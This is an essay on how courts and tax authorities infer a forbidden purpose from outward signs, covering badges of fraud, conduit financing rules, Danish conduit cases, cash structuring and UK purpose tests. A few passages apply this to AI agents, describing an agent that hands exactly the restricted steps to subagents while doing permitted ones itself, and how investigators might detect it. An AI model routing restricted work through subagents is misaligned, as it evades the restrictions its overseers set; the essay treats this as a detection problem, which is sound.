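In 1571 the English Parliament passed a statute against transfers that debtors made to "delay, hinder or defraud" their creditors. Hawarde's *Les reportes del cases in Camera Stellata* records a hearing on such a transfer on 28 April 1602 in the Star Chamber, a court of royal councillors and judges. Pierce owed money to Twyne and several others. He signed a deed giving Twyne all his goods, but kept the deed and went on using and selling the goods. The deed came to light only when an under-sheriff arrived to seize property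 for a different debt. Pierce's and Twyne's supporters, at one point a hundred of them, then fought off the under-sheriff over several days.

The judges found that the deed had "all the badges of fraude", meaning the outward signs of fraud. They listed seven. The deed covered everything Pierce owned, it was falsely backdated, and only one party had made it. Pierce kept the deed, and he still used and sold the goods. The gift was secret until the under-sheriff came. The remaining badge was the intent to defraud the other creditors, which is the conclusion the other six were supposed to support.

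The court also had direct evidence. The scrivener who wrote the deed testified that its purpose was to defraud the other creditors, and according to Hawarde, Twyne more or less admitted it. The court fined Pierce and Twyne £200 each for the fraud and the riot together.

Later judges learned of the case mainly from a report by Sir Edward Coke, who had prosecuted it as Attorney General. The legal historian Emily Kadens has since found many of the original court papers, and Credit Slips' *Of Sheep, Twyne's Case, and a Better Story* (2020) summarises her findings. Twyne seems to have acted as a kind of local banker. Years before the riot, Pierce had conveyed assets to him and kept using them, while Twyne forgave some of Pierce's debts and took on others. The arrangement looked more like a loan with a rescue plan than a sham. Hawarde also records that Pierce did owe Twyne £1,100. The case from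 which lawyers learned to treat continued possession as suspicious may therefore have involved an ordinary way of giving security for a loan.

### The eleven modern factors

Most American states have enacted the Uniform Voidable Transactions Act or its predecessor, both of which descend from the 1571 statute. A creditor can have a transfer set aside if the debtor made it intending to "hinder, delay, or defraud" any creditor, and the Act lists eleven factors that a court may consider in deciding whether the debtor had that intent. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Transfer or obligation voidable as to present or future creditor* adds two more, including whether the transfer was part of legitimate estate or tax planning, which can help the debtor.

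The official comment on the Act collects cases on each of the eleven factors, including many in which the debtor won. The table groups the factors by what they suggest.

| Factors | Why they suggest an intent to defeat creditors | A case in which the transfer stood |
|---|---|---|
| The property went to an insider, such as a relative or an affiliated company, directly or through a secured lender | The debtor can expect to go on benefiting from it | A daughter transferred property to her mother, who gave adequate value and took possession (1955) |
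| The debtor kept possession or control | A genuine buyer normally takes what it has paid for | The debtor gave up possession, which counted against any fraud (1857) |
| The debtor hid the transfer, hid or removed assets, or absconded | Creditors cannot challenge what they do not know about | The parties failed to record a deed, which proved nothing by itself (1950) |
| A creditor had sued or threatened to sue, or the debtor took on a large debt at about the same time | The debtor had a reason to act just then | A lawsuit was pending, but the debtor was solvent and received adequate value (1963) |
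| The price was too low | People rarely give value away without a reason | A father sold to his son somewhat too cheaply, with no other badge present (1946) |
| The debtor transferred nearly everything, or was insolvent or soon became so | The transfer leaves creditors with nothing to collect | The debtor received adequate value, and its insolvency was doubtful (1925) |

A debtor's most common answer to the other signs of intent is that the price was fair, because someone who sells a house for what it is worth still has the money. But money is easier to hide than a house. In a 1922 California case, a debtor sold all his assets for adequate value and shipped the proceeds out of the country, and the court set the sale aside.

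The factor about secured lenders covers transfers made through an intermediary. In one case the comment cites, a lender foreclosed on a steel company's assets at 5 p.m. on a Friday and sold them to an affiliate of the company, lending the affiliate the purchase price. The new business opened on Monday morning, free of the unsecured creditors' claims. Each step was a familiar transaction, but the speed and the identity of the final owner revealed the arrangement.

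### Weighing the badges

Under the official comment, proof of one or more badges is relevant evidence but creates no presumption against the debtor. *May I See Your Badge(s)?* (Foster and Beavens, 2023) collects the formulas that American bankruptcy courts use. One badge may arouse "mere suspicion", while several together can be conclusive unless there is clear evidence of a legitimate purpose. Judge Michael Fagone warned in 2021 that the analysis is not "a mathematical exercise" in which the court ticks boxes and compares totals. The court has to decide from all the evidence why the debtor made the transfer.

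Courts do sometimes count these signs, however. In *McCain Foods USA, Inc. v. Central Processors, Inc.* (2002), the Kansas Supreme Court considered a case involving two failing food companies, Allen and Central, and Glen Shore, an officer and director of both. Allen owed McCain $238,335 for potato wedges. In April 1999 Shore stopped payment on a $125,000 cheque to McCain. Between May and July, the two companies paid $45,000 to Shore and $79,495 to a bank on loans that he had guaranteed and would otherwise have had to repay.

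The trial judge found six of the eleven badges and held that so many raised a presumption of fraud, which Shore failed to rebut. The total is less solid than it looks, because the judge based two of the badges, a concealed transfer and concealed assets, on the same failure to tell McCain about the payments. Shore's own explanation probably hurt him more than the number of badges. He testified that he had stopped the cheque because he could not verify the debt, but two colleagues had told him it was genuine, he never contacted McCain to check, and he received the $45,000 a week after McCain's lawsuit against Allen reached him.

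The payments to the bank raised a further difficulty because the bank was not an insider. The Kansas Supreme Court looked at who had benefited. It held that the legislature had not meant an insider to escape through a "circuitous arrangement", and that courts will not allow people to do indirectly what the law forbids directly.

Creditors often don't have to prove intent. The Act also lets a court set aside a transfer if the debtor received too little for it and was left with too few assets to run its business or pay its debts. Legislatures chose this rule because such a transfer harms creditors whatever the debtor's reason for making it.

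An intent to hinder creditors does not require dishonesty. In *Shapiro v. Wilgus* (1932), a Philadelphia lumber dealer wanted time to pay his debts. A court could hold off a company's creditors by putting the company into receivership, but the dealer could not obtain a receivership as an individual. He formed a company, transferred his business to it and had the company put into receivership. The US Supreme Court accepted that he believed the plan was fair and lawful, but set the transfer aside because he had used the company to obtain a delay that the law denied him.

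### The American conduit regulation

A tax authority examining a conduit has similar outward facts to work with, including who lent to whom, when and on what terms. In 1993 Congress authorised the US Treasury to look through intermediaries in financing transactions where necessary to prevent tax avoidance. The resulting regulation, section 1.881-3, took effect in 1995. Under its current text, in the IRS's *Conduit financing arrangements*, a financing arrangement exists when one person advances money or property and another receives it through at least one intermediary, with a financing transaction at each step. Loans, leases and licences all qualify as financing transactions. Shares qualify only if they resemble debt, for example because the company must buy them back on a fixed date.

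The order of the transactions does not matter. If a parent lends directly to its American subsidiary and a year later transfers the loan to a company in a treaty country in exchange for that company's own promise to pay, the transactions are still a financing arrangement. If related companies leave out a link mainly to avoid the definition, the IRS can treat them as a single intermediary.

The IRS may disregard an intermediary if three conditions hold:

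1. The intermediary's participation reduces American withholding tax.
2. It participates under a tax avoidance plan, meaning a plan that has avoiding this tax as one of its principal purposes.
3. It is related to the lender or the borrower, or it would not have taken part on substantially the same terms without the lender's money.

For the second condition, the IRS considers only why the intermediary took part. A group may have a good reason to finance its American factory but no reason, apart from tax, to send the money through Luxembourg. Lady Justice Falk drew much the same distinction in *BlackRock*. The plan must exist by the time the parties enter into the last of the transactions, but it need not be in writing, and the IRS may infer it from the circumstances.

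The regulation gives a non-exhaustive list of four factors for that inference. The IRS considers how much tax the arrangement saves, though a treaty between the intermediary's country and the United States does not prove a plan by itself. It considers whether the intermediary had enough money of its own to make the loan without the first advance. It also considers the time between the two advances, since a short gap suggests a plan and a long one suggests there was none. A transaction between related companies in the ordinary course of their connected businesses, such as a shipment of parts on credit, is evidence against a plan.

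The regulation does not define a short period in days. In one of its examples, a parent lends $10 million to a finance company for ten years, and twelve months later the finance company lends the same amount to an American subsidiary. The IRS calls the twelve months a short period and treats it as evidence of a plan.

### A worked example

Another example in the regulation shows how the signs combine. A parent company is in a country that has no tax treaty with the United States. It owns a finance company in a country that does have one, and an operating company in the United States. The finance company is a real business with 50 employees, and it manages cash and currency risk for the whole group.

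On 1 January 1995 the parent lends the finance company 15 million German marks, worth $10 million, for ten years at 5%. On 15 March the finance company lends $10 million to the American company for ten years at 8%. It could not have made this loan without the parent's money.

The American company pays $800,000 a year in interest, which the treaty exempts from withholding tax. At the original exchange rate, the finance company pays $500,000 of this to the parent and keeps $300,000. If the American company had paid the parent directly, it would have had to withhold 30%, or $240,000.

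Because the finance company actively manages the risks of these loans, it starts with a presumption in its favour. The IRS can rebut the presumption, but not with the treaty alone. It may, however, infer a plan from the treaty together with the ten-week gap and the finance company's inability to lend without the parent's advance. It would then treat the whole $800,000 as interest paid to the parent and collect $240,000 a year, even though the finance company passed on only $500,000. If the parent had supplied only half of the principal, the IRS could treat only half of the interest as paid to the parent.

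In another example, a foreign manufacturer has for years kept money in an unrelated American bank to pay for its purchases in the United States. The bank lends $5 million to the manufacturer's American subsidiary. The arrangement saves tax because interest on the deposit is exempt from withholding tax, whereas interest that the subsidiary paid directly to its parent would not be. But the balance stays within the range that the business needs, both before and after the loan, which counts as evidence that there was no plan to avoid tax.

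In the second version, the deposit rises far above those needs on 1 January 2000, and the bank lends the subsidiary more money the next day. The bank can take the deposit if the subsidiary fails to repay, and the manufacturer would have lent the money directly if not for the tax. These facts are evidence of a plan. The bank can still avoid being treated as a conduit if it proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have lent on much the same terms without the deposit.

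Both versions involve the same manufacturer, bank and subsidiary and the same types of transaction, but they differ in how the deposit compares with the manufacturer's ordinary practice. An investigator could make the same comparison for an AI agent, although this takes the idea well outside finance. The time between steps would be much less useful as evidence. Companies usually need weeks to arrange two loans, so loans made a day apart suggest coordination. An agent may start a subagent within seconds for any job, so speed would not distinguish a suspicious handover from a routine one.

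Taxpayers and their advisers disliked how much the regulation left to judgment. Several asked for firm presumptions or bright-line tests, according to the document that introduced the regulation, the IRS's *Conduit Arrangements Regulations* (1995). The IRS refused because each case depended on all its facts, but it required companies to keep the relevant records, including board minutes and their investment advisers' papers on how to structure the transaction.

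The IRS's own lawyers could find the signs inconclusive. Marcus (2002), in *Internal Revenue Service National Office Field Service Advice*, considered a foreign group that financed its American companies through a company with one or two employees and leased office space. The company once received new share capital and lent the same amount onward the same day. This looked like a conduit, but the company had other funds available, its board had procedures for reviewing each loan, and some later loans came from interest and repayments on earlier ones. Marcus advised that the IRS needed more facts, especially about how the group had used debt and equity to fund the company. Ordinary shares do not count as a link in a financing arrangement, so a parent that funds such a company with share capital may fall outside the definition, unless the IRS can show that it did so to escape the rule.

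### Matched loans and a retained margin

Before the regulation, American courts decided conduit cases by asking whether the intermediary had received the money as its own. The leading case is the U.S. Tax Court's *Aiken Indus., Inc. v. Comm* (1971). An American company borrowed $2.25 million at 4% from a Bahamian company in the same group. The interest was $90,000 a year, which would normally have been subject to $27,000 in withholding tax. On 30 March 1964 the group formed a company in Honduras, whose treaty with the United States exempted interest "received by" a Honduran company. The next day, the Bahamian company transferred the loan to the new company in exchange for nine promissory notes of $250,000 each, also at 4%.

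The new company therefore had to pay out exactly what it collected on the loan. The IRS asked the court to ignore the company, but the court refused because the company met the treaty's definition of a Honduran corporation. The IRS still won, because the court read the words "received by" as requiring "complete dominion and control" over the money, and this company was only collecting it for the Bahamian lender. The court concluded that the transfer's sole purpose was to obtain the treaty exemption.

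The American company had also told the IRS that it had issued the loan note "in favor of" the Honduran company, without mentioning the original lender. The court thought this had misled the IRS, and used it to reject the argument that the company could rely on the IRS's failure to object. A court looking for badges of fraud would probably also have treated it as evidence of purpose, which this court did not do.

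By contrast, the Seventh Circuit ruled for the taxpayer in *Northern Indiana Public Service Company v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1997). In 1981 an American utility that wanted to borrow from investors in Europe formed a finance subsidiary in the Netherlands Antilles, which was then covered by an American tax treaty. The subsidiary sold $70 million of notes to the investors at 17.25% and lent the money to the utility at 18.25%. The IRS treated the utility as if it had paid the investors directly, and demanded $3,785,250 in withholding tax for each of four years.

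In *Northern Indiana*, the court accepted that the utility had created its subsidiary to avoid withholding tax, but still ruled for the utility. The subsidiary raised money from independent investors and lent it at a one-point margin, which earned it $700,000 a year that it kept and invested for further income. The court regarded this as enough business activity to treat the subsidiary as the real recipient of the interest. In *Aiken*, by contrast, the intermediary made nothing on the loan and no outsider was involved.

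The judges were deciding whether the intermediary did anything with the money besides forward it, and they used the margin as evidence that it did. The strength of the tax motive had little to do with the difference in outcome, since both groups chose their intermediary's country for its treaty.

A margin is fairly weak evidence of that, since a parent that controls both loans can set it. If the Bahamian lender had accepted 3.75%, the Honduran company would have kept $5,625 a year and the group would still have saved most of the tax. When the IRS issued the regulation, it rejected the view that an intermediary is a conduit only if its payments match. It considered matching payments evidence that the intermediary had no business purpose, but did not think a mismatch proved that it had one. In the worked example above, the finance company keeps three percentage points and may still be a conduit.

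The utility's structure would now be pointless for a different reason: American law has exempted most interest paid to unrelated foreign bondholders since 1984. In one of the regulation's examples, a foreign parent sells bonds to the public and lends the proceeds to its American subsidiary. The bondholders would have owed no tax if the subsidiary had issued the bonds itself, so using the parent as an intermediary saves no tax, and the IRS does not need to ask about purpose.

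### The Danish cases

European courts have developed a similar list of signs for conduits inside the EU. Two EU directives exempt certain interest and dividends from withholding tax when a company in one member state pays them to a related company in another. Several Danish companies relied on these directives for payments to parents in Luxembourg, Sweden and Cyprus. The parents ultimately belonged to private equity funds or, in one case, to an American technology group. The Danish tax authority claimed the tax, arguing that the parents were conduits, and the Danish courts asked the EU Court of Justice for guidance.

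The Court of Justice answered on 26 February 2019 in two judgments, *N Luxembourg 1* on interest and *T Danmark* on dividends. It held that a member state must refuse the exemption to an abusive arrangement, even if its own law contains no rule against abuse. Abuse has an objective and a subjective element. Objectively, the arrangement satisfies the formal conditions of the directive without achieving its purpose. Subjectively, those involved intended to gain the advantage by creating the conditions artificially. The court then listed indications from which a national court can find abuse:

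- The company passes on all or nearly all of the money very soon after receiving it.
- It makes only an insignificant taxable profit as a result.
- Its only activity is to receive and pass on the money, judging by its management, accounts, costs, staff and premises.
- It has no real power to use the money, even if no contract obliges it to pass the money on.
- The group set up complicated transactions and internal loans at about the time that major new tax legislation took effect.

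Although the court called the second element subjective, none of these indications describes anyone's state of mind, so a national court can find the intention without an email or a witness. The fourth indication also stops a group from avoiding that finding by leaving out a contract to pass the money on, since a group that controls every company in the chain can make sure the money moves without one.

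The court required the tax authority to prove the abuse, but not to identify the real owner of the money. It also left companies a defence where a direct payment to that owner would have been exempt anyway. In that case the group may have had other reasons for its structure, and the authority cannot object merely because the group paid indirectly.

The Danish courts then applied the list. Denmark's Eastern High Court decided the first two dividend cases in 2021, and the Supreme Court ruled on the appeals in January 2023. One case involved the telecommunications company TDC, which private equity funds owned through Luxembourg. The other involved the Danish subsidiary of the American group NetApp, which had placed a Cypriot company above the subsidiary in 2005. The Cypriot company used a large dividend almost at once to repay a debt to its parent in Bermuda. The Supreme Court held that neither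 the Luxembourg nor the Cypriot company was the beneficial owner of the dividends.

In May 2023 the Supreme Court also ruled for the tax authority in *Takeda* and *NTC Parent*, two private equity cases about interest. The companies argued that investors higher up the chain lived in treaty countries and could have received the money on favourable terms. The court rejected this because the companies had not shown that the money would reach those investors as its real owners. The authority formally has to prove abuse, but once it has shown that the company in the middle is a conduit, the group needs good records of where the money went next.

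### Cash deposits just below a limit

In all these cases, a court can examine a particular transfer and ask what the intermediary did. Sometimes, though, each transaction looks ordinary and only the series is suspicious. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, and it is a crime to "structure" transactions, or split them up to evade that report. If someone pays $95,000 in cash into a bank in ten deposits of $9,500, each deposit would be lawful on its own, but it is hard to think of a reason for choosing that amount ten times other than to avoid the report.

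*Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) briefly settled what else the government had to prove. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and returned with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it would have to report a cash payment of more than $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque. It lent him a car and an employee to take him round the local banks. When he learned that the banks also had to report large cash transactions, he bought cheques for less than $10,000 each at several of them.

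He was clearly trying to avoid the reports, but he argued that he had not known that splitting the payments was illegal. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the government had to prove he knew this, because the statute then punished only those who broke the rule "willfully". Justice Ginsburg reasoned that people may split deposits for reasons that are not obviously wicked, such as fear that bank reports will attract burglars or a wish to hide their wealth from a former spouse.

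Later that year, Congress removed the wilfulness requirement for structuring. The government must now prove that the defendant knew of the bank's reporting duty and split the transactions to evade it, but not that the defendant knew this was a crime. Ginsburg's nervous depositor would probably be guilty today, because the small deposits are meant to stop the bank from reporting, even though the motive is fear of burglars.

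The pattern can prove both remaining elements. In *United States v. MacPherson* (2005), a New York police officer deposited about $258,000 in cash in more than thirty transactions, each below $10,000. The trial judge threw out the jury's guilty verdict because no direct evidence showed that the officer knew about the reports. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit restored the verdict, holding that a jury could reasonably infer from the deposits that he knew of the limit and was trying to stay under it. A person who had never heard of the limit would have had little reason to split up so much cash that way.

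A comparable pattern for an AI agent would be repeatedly handing over exactly the steps a restriction blocked, while doing every permitted step itself. No court has inferred purpose from such a record. The pattern would be stronger evidence than a single handover, though a system designed for innocent reasons could still produce it.

The structuring cases have the same weakness. A café that takes about $9,000 in cash each day and banks it every evening will also produce a series of deposits just under $10,000. The inference of intent is much stronger if the depositor already had the whole sum and chose to divide it, but a list of deposits does not show whether this happened.

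## When the signs are present and the purpose is not

An honest transaction can show the same outward signs as an abusive one, as the café's deposits do, and a tax authority can lose even when nearly all the signs support its case. In *Burlington*, HMRC could show that a deal saved £18.1 million of tax, that both sides knew such a saving was possible, and that the buyer would have made a large loss without it. HMRC still lost in two tribunals and the Court of Appeal.

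### The sale in *Burlington*

The dispute began with the collapse of Lehman Brothers. One of the bank's companies went into administration, a form of insolvency proceeding, in England in September 2008. It turned out to have more than enough money to repay its creditors, which entitled them to interest for the years they had waited. One creditor, a Cayman Islands company that was itself in liquidation, had recovered its principal of £142 million by September 2016 and was waiting only for about £90.7 million in interest.

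The Cayman company expected to lose a fifth of that to British withholding tax. The UK's tax arrangement with the Cayman Islands has no exemption for interest, only a credit against Cayman tax, which was no use to the company in its financial position. In February 2018 its liquidators asked a broker, Jefferies, to sell the right to the interest. Jefferies approached the investment manager for Burlington, an Irish company that had acquired interests in 443 claims against the Lehman company since 2011. Under the treaty between the UK and Ireland, only Ireland may tax interest that an Irish resident beneficially owns, so Burlington expected to reclaim any British tax.

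Burlington paid £83.55 million for the claim, of which the seller received £82.4 million and Jefferies kept £1.15 million. In July 2018 the administrators paid Burlington £72.6 million and withheld the other £18.1 million as tax, which they paid to HMRC in September. Burlington stood to make about £7.15 million if the tax was refunded and to lose about £11 million if it wasn't. The seller was £9.8 million better off than if it had kept the claim and borne the tax. With a refund, the gains to Burlington, the seller and Jefferies would add up to the £18.1 million of tax. HMRC described the deal as withholding tax "arbitrage".

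The First-tier Tribunal found that the seller's liquidators knew the claim was worth about 80% of the interest to them and more to a buyer who would not bear the tax. Such a buyer might be a British company with losses to set against the income, or a resident of a country with a suitable treaty. When the liquidators agreed the price, they neither knew nor cared who was buying. They found out four days later, but by then felt "morally bound" to go through with the sale.

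Burlington's manager knew what the claim was worth to the seller, that Burlington could expect to keep all the interest, and that Jefferies would try other buyers if she made a low offer. She based her price mainly on the size and timing of the payments. She also wanted a 10% rate of return and allowed for a pending appeal in another case that could have cut the interest by about £10 million.

The tribunal concluded that Burlington's only purpose was to make a profit. Burlington had bought many similar claims and took its exemption for granted, so the tribunal called the exemption "merely part of the scenery". It found that the seller had no purpose of using the treaty either, because the seller had agreed to the sale without knowing why the tax would not be a cost to Burlington.

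### Why HMRC lost

HMRC dropped its case about the seller's purpose before the final appeal and concentrated on the buyer's. It argued that the purchase made economic sense only because of the exemption. It added that wanting a profit could not displace the tax purpose, because most tax-motivated deals are also meant to make a profit. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Snowden assumed that obtaining the exemption had been one of Burlington's main purposes, and decided the case on the meaning of "take advantage" in the treaty.

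HMRC's counsel accepted that, on his argument, the phrase meant only obtaining the benefit. The court had already rejected that reading in 2025 in *Vietjet*, a dispute over aircraft loans, where it held that the phrase covers only a use of the exemption contrary to the treaty's object and purpose. Snowden agreed, because on HMRC's reading the treaty would offer Irish residents an exemption and then withdraw it from those who relied on it when deciding what to buy.

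HMRC also wanted the court to start from the position before the sale, when the interest belonged to a Cayman company and was taxable. Snowden saw no logical basis for assuming that the seller would otherwise have kept the claim, since the buyer was independent and had bought at a market price. He started instead from the UK's agreement to let only Ireland tax such interest. One aim of the treaty is to encourage capital to move between the two countries, and he thought a higher Irish bid for a British claim served that aim. The lost tax did not matter, because the treaty was never meant to maximise HMRC's revenue.

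The court rejected one of Burlington's arguments, that the clause applies only to artificial transactions, partly because in 1998 the two governments had removed wording that protected deals done for "bona fide commercial reasons". Artificial steps are still useful evidence of an improper purpose, but a genuine business deal can also abuse a treaty.

Weil's *Use still not abuse*, a law firm's commentary, presents the decision as welcome reassurance for investors who rely on treaty relief when pricing arm's-length deals. Slaughter and May's *Tax and the City* (2026) describes it as relevant to the principal purpose tests in other treaties. That may be right, but those tests don't use the phrase "take advantage", and a taxpayer who relies on their exception may face a burden of proof that Burlington did not face.

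### The conduits that the clause would catch

Snowden tested his conclusion against the OECD's examples of conduit companies by imagining how the Cayman company could have used a conduit. Its liquidators could have formed an Irish subsidiary and given it the claim. The subsidiary would have reclaimed the tax and paid the full £90.7 million to its parent as a dividend. Or the subsidiary could have bought the claim for the full amount of the interest, owed the price to its parent as a loan, and repaid the loan with the interest.

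Either way, the Cayman company would have ended up with £90.7 million instead of £72.6 million. It would have obtained through its subsidiary a benefit that no treaty gave it directly, and Snowden thought the clause would "plainly" have applied.

In the real sale, the seller received a fixed price and kept no stake in what happened next. If the pending appeal had reduced the interest, Burlington would have borne the loss. The two sides also negotiated the price, each seeking a better deal for itself, whereas a parent that owns the buyer can set whatever terms suit its plan.

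That is why the OECD's examples focus on the seller's purpose. Snowden reasoned that a buyer is much less likely to have such a purpose if the seller has none and bargains at arm's length, though he did not rule it out. If an independent buyer promised the seller a share of the tax refund, the sale would be harder to classify, because the seller would still benefit from the exemption.

### When saving tax is the way to make a profit

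The court's assumption about Burlington's purpose let it avoid choosing between two earlier cases. In *Fisher*, the family that had moved its betting business to Gibraltar said it was trying to save the business. In the 1968 case *Kleinwort Benson*, the bank that had bought securities said it was simply making a profit. Neither would have acted without the tax saving, but the judges took opposite views about purpose.

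The bank had paid £305,101 for the debts of a company whose assets were about to be sold. It expected to receive £148,269 in principal and premium and £185,761 in interest. After £71,982 of tax on the interest, it would be left with £262,048, an apparent loss of £43,053. But dealers in securities could leave such interest out of their taxable profits, so the bank could report a loss of about £156,800 and pay less tax on its other income. At the tax rate these figures imply, the reported loss would have saved about £60,800 in tax, giving the bank an overall profit of about £17,700.

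The judge, Mr Justice Cross, compared the bank with a trader who buys goods for £20 and sells them for £30. The trader always means to deduct the £20 when working out the tax, but it would be ridiculous to say he bought the goods to get the deduction. HMRC objected in *Burlington* that the trader would make a profit even without a deduction, whereas the bank would not. Lady Justice Falk replied that tax rates in 1968 were above 40%, and a 40% tax on the whole £30 would have been £12, which is more than the trader's £10 profit. Without the deduction, even an ordinary sale would therefore have made a loss.

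Falk suggested that the two cases differ because they applied different laws. The law in *Kleinwort Benson* expressly gave dealers the treatment the bank relied on, and Parliament cannot have meant to withdraw it whenever it affected a price. The law in *Fisher* gave the family no such advantage and existed to stop people avoiding tax by moving assets abroad. The first tribunal in *Fisher* had also found that the family's only reason for the move was the lower duty.

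This explains much of the difference, but the question then becomes whom the law was meant to benefit. A conduit company also claims an exemption that a treaty expressly gives to residents of its country. The court in *Burlington* could address that question directly because the rule included the words "take advantage". Where a purpose rule has no such words, it is still unsettled in English law whether a buyer who needs a tax relief to make a profit has obtaining that relief as a main purpose.

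### An inevitable saving of a different tax

In *Hugh Edward Mark Osmond v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), the Upper Tribunal ruled for two men who had openly set out to save tax. Hugh Osmond and Matthew Allen had invested in a company called Xercise in the 1990s under the Enterprise Investment Scheme, which can exempt investors from capital gains tax when they dispose of their shares. Early in 2015 Allen feared that a new government would abolish the relief. No outside buyer was available, so in March a holding company that had replaced Xercise bought back some of the two men's shares, paying £9 million to Allen and £11 million to Osmond, with no capital gains tax due from either.

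HMRC tried to tax the money as income under a rule that applies if a main purpose of a share transaction was to obtain an "income tax advantage". The statute measures this advantage by comparing the capital gains tax the shareholder owes with the income tax that would have been due on a dividend. Because the relief had reduced the capital gains tax to nil, HMRC argued that anyone who aimed at the relief necessarily aimed at an income tax advantage. The First-tier Tribunal accepted this as "remorseless statutory logic", although it would otherwise have found that saving income tax was not a main purpose of either man.

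The Upper Tribunal reversed the decision. The statutory definition could be used to show that the men had obtained an advantage, but not to attribute to them a purpose they did not have. The tribunal relied on Falk's point in *BlackRock* that even an inevitable effect is not necessarily part of the purpose.

The outward signs had favoured HMRC. The men acted shortly before an election, they had known for years that dividends were taxable, and they set the price so that no part of it would count as income. But the First-tier Tribunal believed that they already had plenty of cash and did not want to take money out of the company. They would have secured the relief without any transaction if the law had allowed it. So it was unrealistic to compare the buyback with a £20 million dividend that neither man would have taken.

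HMRC had not challenged these findings, though the Upper Tribunal said they may have been "generous" to the two men. Another tribunal might have inferred from the same price and timing that avoiding income tax was part of the plan.

### Preventing a debt and hiding from one

The exact wording of the forbidden purpose also mattered in the Court of Appeal's *Christopher Purkiss v Tim Kennedy & Ors* (2025). The company in that case, Ethos Solutions, sold a tax avoidance scheme to self-employed people. It employed them on a low wage, hired them out for much more and kept a fee that averaged about 13.4%. It sent most of the rest to a trust in Jersey, which lent the money to the workers. One worker's clients paid £9,240, of which he received about 89%, mostly as loans on which Ethos deducted no tax.

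HMRC decided that Ethos should have deducted income tax and national insurance. On 4 December 2012 it assessed the company for about £2.3 million, and two weeks later Ethos went into liquidation without paying. The liquidator sued the workers under section 423 of the Insolvency Act 1986, the modern English counterpart of the 1571 statute on fraudulent transfers. The section lets a court reverse a gift or a sale at too low a price if the debtor acted with the purpose of putting assets beyond the reach of someone who has a claim or may later have one, or of otherwise prejudicing that person's interests in the claim.

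The liquidator mainly argued that Ethos wanted to prevent HMRC from having a claim, and so wanted to prejudice HMRC's interests. Lord Justice Newey rejected this because the section protects people who have or may acquire claims, and if a tax plan works, HMRC has no claim to protect. He gave the example of a parent who gives property to a child at university, partly because the child will pay no tax on the income. On the liquidator's argument, the parent would have the same purpose as a debtor who hides assets. Newey also thought the policy behind the section is that people must pay their debts before they make gifts, and that someone who stops a debt from arising does not breach that policy.

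The liquidator also argued that Ethos had a fallback aim of making the tax hard to collect if the scheme failed. He pointed to several signs that a court might have treated as badges of fraud:

- The money went to an offshore trust.
- Ethos had only £100 of share capital.
- Ethos told the workers that they did not have to report the loans to HMRC.
- When HMRC asked about payments to the trust, Ethos said that only the trustee had the information, although its own records would have shown them.
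- Ethos told HMRC that the loans were "fully commercial", but its leaflet for workers said that they were "NOT commercial loans".

The trial judge refused to infer the fallback aim. No document hinted at it, and Ethos had disclosed the total payments to the trust in its published accounts. Its advice about reporting the loans was consistent with a belief that the scheme worked, and people who believe that have less reason to plan for its failure. Newey thought the company's answers to HMRC were "plainly unsatisfactory" but saw no ground for overturning the judge's conclusion. He added that a different judge might well have made different findings. One of the company's two directors had died before the trial and the other did not testify, so the court heard from no one who had run the scheme.

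### How an act is done and why

The US Supreme Court's *Regalado Cuellar v. United States* (2008) involved much stronger evidence of concealment. In July 2004 Texas police stopped Humberto Regalado Cuellar as he drove towards Mexico. They found nearly $81,000, wrapped in plastic bags and duct tape, in a secret compartment under the rear floor of his car. Someone had spread animal hair in the back, apparently to mask the smell of marijuana, and splashed mud on the car's body to cover signs of recent work.

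A jury convicted Cuellar of money laundering, and he was sentenced to six and a half years. The statute made it a crime to take criminal proceeds out of the country knowing that the transportation was "designed in whole or in part" to conceal their nature, location, source, ownership or control. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. Justice Thomas read "designed" to refer to purpose, so the government had to prove that the trip to Mexico was meant to conceal one of these facts about the money. The secret compartment showed that someone wanted to get the money across the border unseen, but it was weak evidence of why the money was going to Mexico.

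The government's own expert had given a different reason for the trip, testifying that smugglers generally send the money back to Mexico to pay the leaders of the operation. The government also showed that the town to which Cuellar was driving had a cash economy, where dollars might be harder to trace. But it had no evidence that Cuellar knew of this effect or intended it.

Thomas noted that when everyone knows what an act will cause, a jury will often infer that the person who did it wanted that result. Justice Alito, writing separately, explained how the government could have supplied the missing proof of purpose. It could have shown that people who move drug money commonly know that taking it to Mexico makes it harder to trace. A jury could then have inferred that the planners wanted this effect and that a courier would know they did.

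In *MacPherson*, the police officer's pattern of small cash deposits was enough to prove intent because splitting deposits was a way of evading the bank's reports, which was the aim the law forbade. Cuellar's precautions served a different aim from the one forbidden by the statute he was charged under. He might have had more difficulty under another federal statute, which makes it a crime to hide more than $10,000 and carry it abroad to evade a currency report.

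### Combining the signs

A little arithmetic can show how several suspicious facts can prove less than they seem to. A likelihood ratio measures how much more often a sign appears when the forbidden purpose is present than when it is absent. Suppose that money leaves the intermediary on the day it arrives in 60% of abusive arrangements and 20% of innocent ones. The ratio for that sign is 3. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

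An investigator thinks that one in five arrangements of a certain kind is abusive, so the odds of abuse are 1 to 4 before any of the signs come to light. The investigator then finds that the money left the same day, which has a ratio of 3. The intermediary also has no staff and keeps almost no margin, and each of these signs has a ratio of 2. If the three signs are independent, the investigator multiplies the odds by each ratio:

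1/4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 3

The odds are now 3 to 1 in favour of abuse, or a probability of 75%. That would satisfy a civil court's standard of more likely than not.

The signs are independent only if finding one of them makes the others no more likely, both among innocent arrangements and among abusive ones. That is often untrue. A group might have an ordinary treasury company that uses its parent's staff, charges almost no margin and sweeps its account every evening. All three signs would then come from one innocent cause. If the second and third add nothing once the investigator knows about the first, only the strongest should count:

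1/4 × 3 = 3/4

Odds of 3 to 4 are a probability of about 43%, which is below the civil standard. The result also depends on the starting odds, as the table shows.

| Odds of abuse before the signs | Probability if all three signs are independent | Probability if only the strongest counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 92% | 75% |
| 1 to 4 | 75% | 43% |
| 1 to 20 | 38% | 13% |

The trial judge in *McCain* mistakenly counted one concealment as two badges of fraud. An investigator could easily make the same mistake with an AI agent, although no court has yet considered such a case. If a developer's software makes an agent delegate every database query, a handover within seconds, a narrow instruction and the immediate return of a file may all result from that design.

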